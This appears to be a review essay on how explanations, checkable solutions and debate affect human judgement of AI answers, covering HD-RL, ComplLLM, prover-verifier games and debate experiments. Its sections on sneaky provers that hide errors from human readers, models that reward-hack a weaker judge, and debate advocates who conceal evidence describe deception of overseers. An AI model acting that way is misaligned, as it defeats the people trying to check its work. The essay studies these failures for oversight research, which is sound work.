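If people had been equally likely to be assigned to each arm, chance would produce groups this unequal less than once in a billion trials. The arms may have had different odds, or more people may have left some arms before making a decision that counted. If people left at different rates, the groups may not be fully comparable. Those who stayed made about the same number of decisions in every arm, between 10 and 12 on average.

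### Why simulated decisions fell short

When Qwen 3.6 played the role of the participants, it was right 76.4% of the time, 25 percentage points more often than people who saw the same kind of hints. Shu and colleagues suggest that it could already recognize AI writing. Its decisions therefore contained little information about which hints help people who can't.

GRPO probably made this worse. If Qwen 3.6 recognizes an AI post whatever the hints, every set of hints gets a high q, and GRPO magnifies the trivial differences between them when it divides by the standard deviation. Sets with q of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 get advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so training penalizes the last set as if it were badly misleading. Training then depends on small quirks in how one language model responds to another's wording.

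The resulting hints often suggested the wrong answer. For an AI-written plea for help with a computer engineering project, the hints were to look for "emotional vulnerability" and informal fillers like "honestly". These would mislead most people, though not a reader who already knew that an AI had written the post.

Simulated users have been unreliable in other tasks. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In the more controlled of its two tests, the best model's estimates of how often people relied on the AI were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given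 an error of only 4.6 points.

Wang and Hu used older open models, but newer ones may not solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike, and more capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

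### The missing comparisons

Since every group in the trial saw hints, the result shows only that HD-RL's hints were better than three other kinds. Past experiments suggest that people without hints would have done noticeably worse. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), unaided people identified AI-written personal profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy, and training raised accuracy on other texts only to about 55%.

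Feedback alone can have a larger effect than that. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who weren't, and neither group saw explanations. Pairs are easier to judge than single texts, so these figures don't apply directly to single texts. But if participants in the HD-RL trial got feedback, as they did in the first stage, it may account for some of their accuracy.

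The first stage can't serve as the missing comparison, because its hints may have misled people. People did worse than chance on AI posts, and with GPT-5.4's hints they recognized only 37% of them. Part of HD-RL's advantage may come from not misleading people.

The trial also had no group that saw the AI's verdict. The model that Shu and colleagues trained on its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time in testing. Anyone who accepted its verdicts would have been about 22 percentage points more accurate than people who saw HD-RL's hints. Even the untrained Qwen 3.6 scored 76.4% on the first-stage posts. The human-AI team was therefore far from complementary performance.

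People might not have accepted the verdicts. In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, highlights and similar reviews helped only slightly when participants didn't see the AI's answer. Showing the answer raised accuracy by a relative 21% or so, but people still did much worse than the AI. Withholding the verdict leaves more of the judgment to the user, as Shu and colleagues intended. A trial comparing people who see the verdict with people who don't would measure how much accuracy is lost by withholding it.

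### Teaching people or hinting at the answer

A hint can reveal the AI's verdict without stating it. In Shu and colleagues' examples, one human post begins with the writer's recent business degree, and an AI post begins with the writer's age and country. HD-RL's hints describe the first opening as "first-person personal context" and the second as "structured self-disclosure". They also describe a list in the human post as loosely punctuated and one in the AI post as neatly organized, so someone could classify both posts correctly from the adjectives alone.

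HD-RL's reward treats this the same as teaching, since it depends only on whether people are likely to answer correctly. An undated blog post, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, which sketches a similar way of training explanations against a fixed model of human guesses, gives the relevant formula:

P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)

The hints e should change a reader's estimate of the author y only if they are more likely for one author than the other. Suppose the word "structured" appears in the hints for 60% of AI posts and 20% of human posts. An undecided reader who sees this hint should be 75% sure that an AI wrote the post. The formula gives the same result whether the reader inspects the sentences or just trusts the hint.

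The first-stage decisions allow a rough estimate of how much an implied verdict could achieve. On AI posts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hints used language that suggests an AI, and 37.3% when they used language that suggests a person, though Shu and colleagues caution that the posts themselves may also have differed. Suppose HD-RL's hints suggest an AI for 86% of AI posts, about as often as the verdict-trained model was right, and people respond to them as they did in the first stage. Accuracy on AI posts would then be 0.86 × 65.3% + 0.14 × 37.3%, or about 61%, close to the trial's estimate of 60.7%. An implied verdict would therefore be enough to explain the result, though this doesn't prove that people were following one.

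If that is what happened, people should do badly whenever the model misjudges the post. If it took a person's sincere appeal for help to be AI-written, its hints would mention "emotionally calibrated" phrasing, and readers would have little reason to doubt them. By the same rough figures, accuracy on AI posts would fall by almost three points for every ten-point drop in how often the hints lean toward the correct answer. Such a drop is quite possible outside the experiment, because hints that suit one model's style may not suit another's. GPT-5.4 wrote all the AI posts for training and testing, with instructions to avoid emojis, bullet points and too many long dashes.

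An implied verdict is also harder to recognize as the system's opinion than an open one. Readers can weigh "AI, 80% sure" as an opinion, but they may take "structured self-disclosure" for an observation about the text.

### How to tell the difference

One test is to show people the hints without the post, and with all quotations removed. If they still identify the author about 64% of the time, reading the post added nothing. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on a detector that writes its reasons before its verdict. They masked the words "AI" and "human" in the reasons and gave only the remaining text to a simple classifier, which recovered the verdict 99.8% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, the classifier still recovered it 97.8% of the time. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasons match the verdicts, but it also means that a reader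 could learn the verdict from the wording of the reasons without looking at the text being judged.

A high score on this test would not be conclusive by itself, because a true and useful observation about a post also helps to predict its author. The opposite error is to treat every predictive explanation as good. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written reasons, tries to correct for "label leakage", in which a poor explanation looks informative because it restates the answer.

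A cleaner test would give everyone the same list of hints for every post. A fixed list can't reveal anything about a particular post, so any improvement over no hints must come from knowing what to look for. Researchers could also remove the hints after 20 posts and see whether people still do better than a group that had only feedback. People do seem able to learn to detect AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that frequent users of language models detect it well, while people who rarely or never use them detect it poorly and overestimate their ability.

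To measure the harm from mistakes, researchers could have the model write hints that favor the wrong author, count how many people follow them, and tell participants afterward that the hints were misleading. Shu and colleagues have released their data, so a first answer may not require new participants. Others could sort the trial's decisions by whether the hints favored the right author and compare accuracy between the two sets.

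### Signals that complement a recommendation

HD-RL does not give the user a recommendation. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing recommendation and trains a language model to point out information that the recommendation doesn't account for. In the main example, one AI estimates the risk of heart trouble from a chest radiograph. The language model then reads the radiologist's written report and picks out findings, called signals, that should change the decision. If the estimate is low but the report mentions fluid around the lungs, that finding may be worth showing to the doctor.

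The training goal is the *complementary value* of the signals:

complementary value = best expected score with the signals and the recommendation − best expected score with the recommendation alone

As in the value-of-information calculations, "best" refers to a rational agent, so ComplLLM needs no data on human decisions.

ComplLLM's training has four steps. First, a language model lists the signals that appear in the training texts. A regression then estimates how the truth depends on the signals and the recommendation. Next, ComplLLM learns to reproduce, for each case, the smallest set of signals that improves on the recommendation. Finally, GRPO rewards it according to how much of the possible improvement its signals achieve. A signal that isn't in the text gets no reward. HD-RL lacks this safeguard, so its user model could reward an invented observation if people would find it convincing.

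When the recommendation cannot be improved, ComplLLM receives the full reward only if it shows no signals. If the score is accuracy, as in Guo, Hartline and colleagues' evaluation, signals can improve on the recommendation only when it is wrong. Showing any signal therefore also reveals that the recommendation is probably wrong, regardless of the signal's content.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues tested ComplLLM in a preregistered study in which 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Participants always saw a label based on the judgments of one demographic group, and the correct answer was the majority view of all the annotators. Each person judged seven conversations with each kind of help.

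| Shown with the label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the label | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| ComplLLM's signals | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| Another AI's verdict | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

This study includes the two comparisons missing from the HD-RL trial, and ComplLLM's signals beat both. The AI's verdict didn't help, although in principle it contained the most information. This contrasts with Lai and Tan's result and suggests that a group shown verdicts in the HD-RL trial might have fallen well short of the model's 86%.

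The study doesn't demonstrate complementary performance either. Across the data set, the demographic group's label was right 84.7% of the time. If the conversations in the study were typical, participants could have gained far more by accepting every label than they did from ComplLLM's signals. Their accuracy with the label alone was no better than chance, so they either gave it little weight or faced unusually hard cases. Participants also differed widely in how much the signals helped them.

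The gains are smaller for a user who makes full use of the recommendation. Guo, Hartline and colleagues estimate that the signals could raise the best achievable accuracy from 84.7% to 87.8% on toxicity and from 81.9% to 83.9% on heart trouble. Two physicians who reviewed cases mostly found the heart signals sensible. In one case, ComplLLM missed the patient's history of cardiac problems, which one of them considered relevant.

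### Models that perform better than they explain

In the HD-RL trial, the model trained on its own verdicts was right about 86% of the time, but people who read its hints were right only 55% of the time. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of gap in problem solving in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*. In their experiment, 118 people discussed strategies with a language model and then carried out the solution alone. Models with better benchmark scores tended to be better partners, but there were significant exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for.

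Their design is a stricter test of teaching than the HD-RL trial, because people do the work after the AI is gone. A version of HD-RL meant to teach could likewise reward hints according to how accurately people judge later posts without hints. But each person would see many hints before those later posts, so researchers would need far more than 21,263 decisions to work out which hints had helped.

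## Explanations that help people check the answer

A user who can check a recommendation doesn't have to guess whether to trust the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let users check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. They compiled 29 experimental results on AI-assisted decisions, most of them with feature attributions. Explanations helped teams beat both the user alone and the AI alone in only five, and Fok and Weld say people could use the explanation to verify the answer in all five. Teams also beat both in three other cases, but they had done so with the AI's confidence score and no explanation.

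Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern supports their thesis but doesn't really test it. Being able to check an explanation also isn't always enough. Readers could compare the explanations of logic questions with the text, but only the explanations from ChatGPT-5, not those written by people, clearly raised accuracy.

### A path through a maze

Suppose a user asks an AI whether a maze has a path from the entrance to a certain exit, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution seems to take exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

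A reliable check is enough for complementary performance. Let p be the AI's accuracy and s the user's accuracy alone. If the user accepts every right recommendation, rejects every wrong one and then solves the rejected cases alone, team accuracy is

A = p + (1 − p)·s

This is higher than both p and s unless one of them is already perfect or useless. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time. A person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with its help, and a person who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. (The formula assumes that the user does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others.)

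Small changes to the question can make the same explanation much less useful. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning failed, but another path to the exit may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. But the user would still have to trust that each path is the shortest, since a detour on one could make the wrong exit look closest.

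The same kind of explanation can let people check the AI's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm when a treaty was signed. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld think most tasks in this field are like the film review task.

### Help without a check

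Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to help. They argue that this claim is based on the mistaken assumption that an explanation is useful only if it directly reveals the true answer, when people can also combine the explanation with the case and the AI's prediction. Even a general statement about the AI's accuracy, which is the same for every case, may help people more than an explanation that reveals more about the answer. For instance, a warning that the AI is unreliable may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

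Suppose the dermatologist's AI is right on 95% of photographs without a ruler and 50% of those with one, and the dermatologist is right on 80% of both kinds. If a fifth of the photographs contain a ruler, the AI alone is right 86% of the time. The doctor can't use a note that the AI does badly when a ruler is visible to verify its answer about any particular mole. But a doctor who follows the AI only when there is no ruler, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, will be right 92% of the time, which is better than either alone.

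Fok and Weld could accept this example. They mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there, and they agree that such knowledge can lead to complementary performance. But they doubt that explanations of individual recommendations add much to that knowledge. The two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed don't settle the question, because explanations did not produce complementary performance in either.

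The disagreement also depends on what counts as a check. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and expect that even drawing 90% of the path would help. If every clue about whether the AI is right counts as partial verification, their thesis is close to a truism. The thesis is more substantial if it means that a user should be able to confirm the answer with much less work than solving the problem would take.

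### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it.

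The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people alone had been right 83.5% of the time in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

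In the first study, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. The estimated effect in large mazes was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. This is probably on the log-odds scale, in which case it would cut the acceptance of wrong answers from, for example, 70% to about 30%. Accuracy in large mazes also rose, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

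In the second study, some people got the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Both versions contain the same information, so a rational agent would do equally well with either. But real users needed more effort to check the written version, and that difference determined whether the explanation helped them.

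In a small exploratory study, one group of 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could be several percent. A real AI could rarely offer this help, because a system that can detect its own illegal move could correct its answer instead of coloring the mistake.

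The last two studies looked at what people gain by checking. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. They also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations for harder mazes.

Checking an AI's answer is better than accepting it only when the AI is wrong, so checking gains at most (1 − p)·B per case on average, where p is the probability that the AI is right and B is the value of a correct answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, that limit is 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. If it were right 98% of the time, the limit would be 1 cent even at the high bonus. As AI systems improve, explanations therefore have to become easier to check, or users will reasonably stop checking and miss the remaining mistakes.

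### Training models to be checkable

The reasoning behind a maze solution is easy to draw. For a language model's written solution, developers can instead train the model to write so that a weaker judge can check its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, building on an idea that Anil and colleagues had tried on toy problems in 2021. The tasks were grade-school word problems, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger models and harder questions.

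A model rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. It would solve a problem several ways in a single answer. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The alternative uses two models. A large *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

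- *Completeness*: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

In the earlier notation, completeness requires h = 1 on the prover's own solutions, and soundness requires f = 0 even against a prover trying to deceive. Approval training has no equivalent of soundness. Neural networks cannot meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for approximate versions.

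To encourage soundness, they trained the prover in two roles, using a different prompt for each. It had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in the *helpful* role and with incorrect ones in the *sneaky* role.

Training went in rounds. Each round began with the verifier, which learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. If V is the verifier's score, its loss is

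−log σ( V(right) − V(wrong) ) + λ·V²

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The first term is small when the right solution scores higher. If the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one −1, for example, it is 0.13, and if the scores are the other way round, it is 2.13. The second term only keeps the scores close to zero.

The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against this fixed verifier, on a separate set of problems. For each problem and role, it wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score to get V′. The reward that worked best was

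- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

| Role | Solution | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Helpful | Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sneaky | Right | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Either | Right or wrong | −0.1 | −1 |

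This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct. A helpful prover is penalized more for a right solution that scores slightly below average than for a wrong one that scores somewhat above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles quickly developed different styles. They suspect the verifier learned to recognize the styles and so learned little about spotting mistakes.

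The next round started again from the original versions of both models. The only change was that the new verifier also trained on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones that had fooled earlier verifiers. Over the rounds, new sneaky provers needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept.

The method worked when the verifier was built with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out that better settings would have helped.

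### What the theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealized version of this game. The verifier first commits to a rule for accepting solutions, taking into account that the helpful and sneaky provers will then choose their best responses to it. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is an outcome of such a game in which no player could gain by choosing differently. According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form such an equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

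The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The provers can use any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem.
- Every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution.
- The verifier's loss is zero only when its verdict matches the truth.
- A prover always prefers a solution that fits its role to one that doesn't, and among those that fit, it prefers the one with the higher score.

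The proof works by assuming that a condition fails. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would choose that solution, and the verifier would incur a loss. If the helpful prover's solution to a problem were wrong, the prover could do better by switching to a correct one.

The second half of the proof also assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero. This requires that some available verifier can already reject every wrong solution and accept at least one right solution to each problem. No small model may be able to do this, in which case the game could still have an equilibrium, but one with mistakes. The theorem therefore shows that the game has the right goal when that goal is reachable, but not that a weak verifier can reach it or that training will find it. The reward that worked best in practice also breaks the assumption about preferring solutions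 that fit the role.

### Could people check the solutions?

The verifier stood in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions under the 45-second limit. The contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments. About half the solutions were wrong, so persuasion alone could not have raised the contractors' accuracy.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the last round, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before any of this training, but no easier. The training thus prevented the usual loss of readability. The model also solved substantially more problems than it had before training, though still fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

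The legibility tax might be avoidable. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest instead training one model to find the answer by whatever reasoning works best, and another to turn that reasoning into a solution people can check.

The evidence about soundness is less reassuring. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell from round to round. Late in training, a typical sneaky solution was sensible except for one error, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. But if the result holds, a verifier that is hard to fool doesn't protect people who read the same solutions, and the training that makes an honest model easier to check also produces a model that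 is good at hiding errors from people.

In another version of the pilot, the prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much as in approval training. People judged its solutions no more accurately in later rounds, even though the verifier had become somewhat harder to fool.

### Solutions that a weaker model can continue

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test of whether a weaker partner can follow a solution. It calls a solution intelligible if the weaker model can take over partway through, at least for a few steps, without causing the solution to fail. The test doesn't require defining clear writing in advance or collecting ratings of it.

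In *tandem training*, a stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which of them writes each word. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write similar text. The junior never changes. If the senior uses notation the junior can't follow, the junior will often derail the solution, so the senior learns to avoid that notation. After training, the senior works alone.

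West and colleagues tested this on grade-school word problems with two versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The senior had extra training on such problems and solved 39% of them, while the junior solved 24%. The senior had also learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which the junior never did. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers with these brackets fell from 99% to 0%, at which point its accuracy was 33%.

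Making the senior easier to follow probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers trained it the same way without the junior, its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 40% to 34%, and the brackets stayed. They suspect that the training method favored easy problems because it discarded all failed solutions. Versions that also learned from failures largely avoided the drop.

In other tests, the two models had instructions in different languages. The senior model switched to the junior's language, usually after briefly writing in English, even if neither had started in English.

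These results show that a model adapts its style to a partner, but dropping brackets and changing language are small steps toward being understood. A human reader would have had little trouble with the brackets. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people find the solutions easier to check. The method also has nothing like a sneaky prover. It rewards right solutions that a weaker model can continue, but doesn't reward the senior for making its wrong solutions easy to spot. West and colleagues warn that text which is easier to continue could also be more persuasive.

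### Evidence or a verdict

Showing the evidence for an answer is often the quickest way to make it checkable. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers with no special training in fact-checking to judge whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were factually accurate, a task that matters for supervising AI. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

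On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the assistant gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

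The researchers then tested different kinds of help with the 280 hard sentences, comparing ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Search results with quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other form of help made a significant difference overall.

Forms of help that included an argued verdict had large effects that canceled out. With quotations, reasoning and verdicts, people were right on 86% of the sentences the assistant had judged correctly, more than with any other form of help. But they did significantly worse than people without help on the sentences it had judged incorrectly (p < 0.001). With only the search results and quotations, people were right on 79.3% of the sentences the assistant had judged correctly and 64.0% of those it had judged incorrectly, compared with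 71.3% and 61.5% without help. (The figures without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67% instead of 69.3%, so one of them may be a misprint.) Neither the search results alone nor two opposing arguments shown together had an effect.

This fits Fok and Weld's thesis. A reader can compare a quotation with the sentence in question, and the quotation may be informative even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it. An argued verdict also gives the reader a conclusion, which is easier to accept than to check. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between sources and explanations.

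The evidence is weaker than it would be from a single comparison, because nine comparisons were made against the unassisted group. Even if no form of help works, there is a 37% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. In a follow-up, people shown quotations judged the hard sentences by majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% without help. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some had more practice. When the researchers later tested practiced people without help, the same division of labor reached 90.3%.

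By that stage, quotations no longer helped (p = 0.647), and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004). The evidence that argued verdicts do harm on hard cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help to people's skill, since help that works for beginners could hold back experts.

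### Answers that no affordable check can reach

Some answers can't be checked when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later defaults. A bank that follows the AI's advice in both cases will be right once and wrong once, although it had no way to tell the applicants apart. They therefore propose judging users by their strategy, and counting reliance on the AI as appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the user to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's advice is sensible even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

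Other answers are hard to justify in words. People recognize faces easily but struggle to explain how, and Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. A dermatologist may also struggle to explain why a mole looks wrong.

When users can't fully check an AI's answer, an explanation can still reveal a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons and can also be right for a bad one. When it is right for a bad reason, users may reject the correct answer, and even those who don't still have to solve the problem alone.

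Training for checkability has the same limitation. Kirchner and colleagues needed the right answer to every training problem to reward the prover and train the verifier. They hope that a model trained this way will stay checkable on problems whose answers aren't known, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

Often a check exists but is impractical to use every time. A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, and no heat map or written argument can replace it, but doctors can't remove every mole. An explanation that helps a dermatologist identify the moles on which the AI is most likely to be wrong would be useful even if it couldn't confirm any diagnosis, because it would help the dermatologist decide which moles to biopsy.

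## Showing arguments on both sides

When users can't check an AI's answer, a second AI can look for flaws in it. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. In an earlier example, an AI made an accurate case for "melanoma" but left out that the mole had looked the same for twenty years. An opponent arguing for "nevus" would have good reason to mention that.

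Debate works only if the right answer is easier to argue for than the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This has to hold for the particular judge. If a false claim is simple and its refutation depends on cell biology, a patient may believe the claim even though a pathologist would not.

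### One advocate or two

The signal detection model described earlier shows how an opponent affects the judge's decisions. Suppose arguments for right answers seem stronger to the judge than arguments for wrong ones by one standard deviation on average (d′ = 1), and half of all advocates argue for a wrong answer. With a neutral threshold, a judge who hears one advocate is right 69% of the time. If all advocates then become more convincing by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the judge accepts 93% of right answers but also 69% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 62%.

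A judge who hears both sides and picks the stronger argument is right with probability

Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a rate. For d′ = 1 this is 76%, and it stays at 76% when both sides become equally more convincing, because the improvements cancel out. But if the wrong side is easier to argue by the same margin (d′ = −1), the judge is right only 24% of the time. The formula assumes that the strengths of the two arguments vary independently.

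Researchers call the version with one advocate *consultancy* and compare debate with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. But the usual experiments make the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a good AI is wrong much less often.

### Stories the judge could not read

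Michael and colleagues asked hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The advocates could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the advocates' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most advocates were experienced student debaters, and in some sessions GPT-4 was the advocate instead.

The next year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Their 21 judges couldn't see the stories either.

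| Experiment | Advocates | Judges without help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The ten-point advantage with human debaters was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the single-advocate sessions months after the debates had begun, so the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways. GPT-4 was not persuasive enough when arguing for wrong answers to test the idea properly. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advocates for wrong answers, by contrast, deceived their judges 40% of the time.

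The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human advocate, the judge failed to get the key evidence from an advocate who was hiding it. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skillful advocates to worsen the first problem and reduce the second.

### Making the advocates more persuasive

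Khan and colleagues tested this prediction with AI judges. They had models write many versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive one, without telling it which answer was right. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advocates became more persuasive.

The model above explains part of this, since persuasion that helps both sides equally cancels out only in a debate. But the gap between arguments for right and wrong answers also changed. Single advocates improved more when arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve on wrong ones. In debates, the advantage of having the right answer grew instead. A skilled advocate for a wrong answer can quote only the passages that support it, but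 in a debate, a skilled opponent can find the ones left out.

The benefit of showing both sides depends on evidence that the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story. Judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. The evidence on persuasiveness from human judges is also more limited. People were less accurate when weaker models debated, but those debates used different questions.

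Khan and colleagues only selected arguments, whereas training a model to win debates puts more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answer.

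In early trials, however, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge mistook for good ones. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to such tricks by default. The study had no human judges.

### When the judge can see the problem

Much of the benefit in the story experiments may come from revealing text that the judge could not see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), AI judges did better with debate than with a randomly assigned single advocate on every task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

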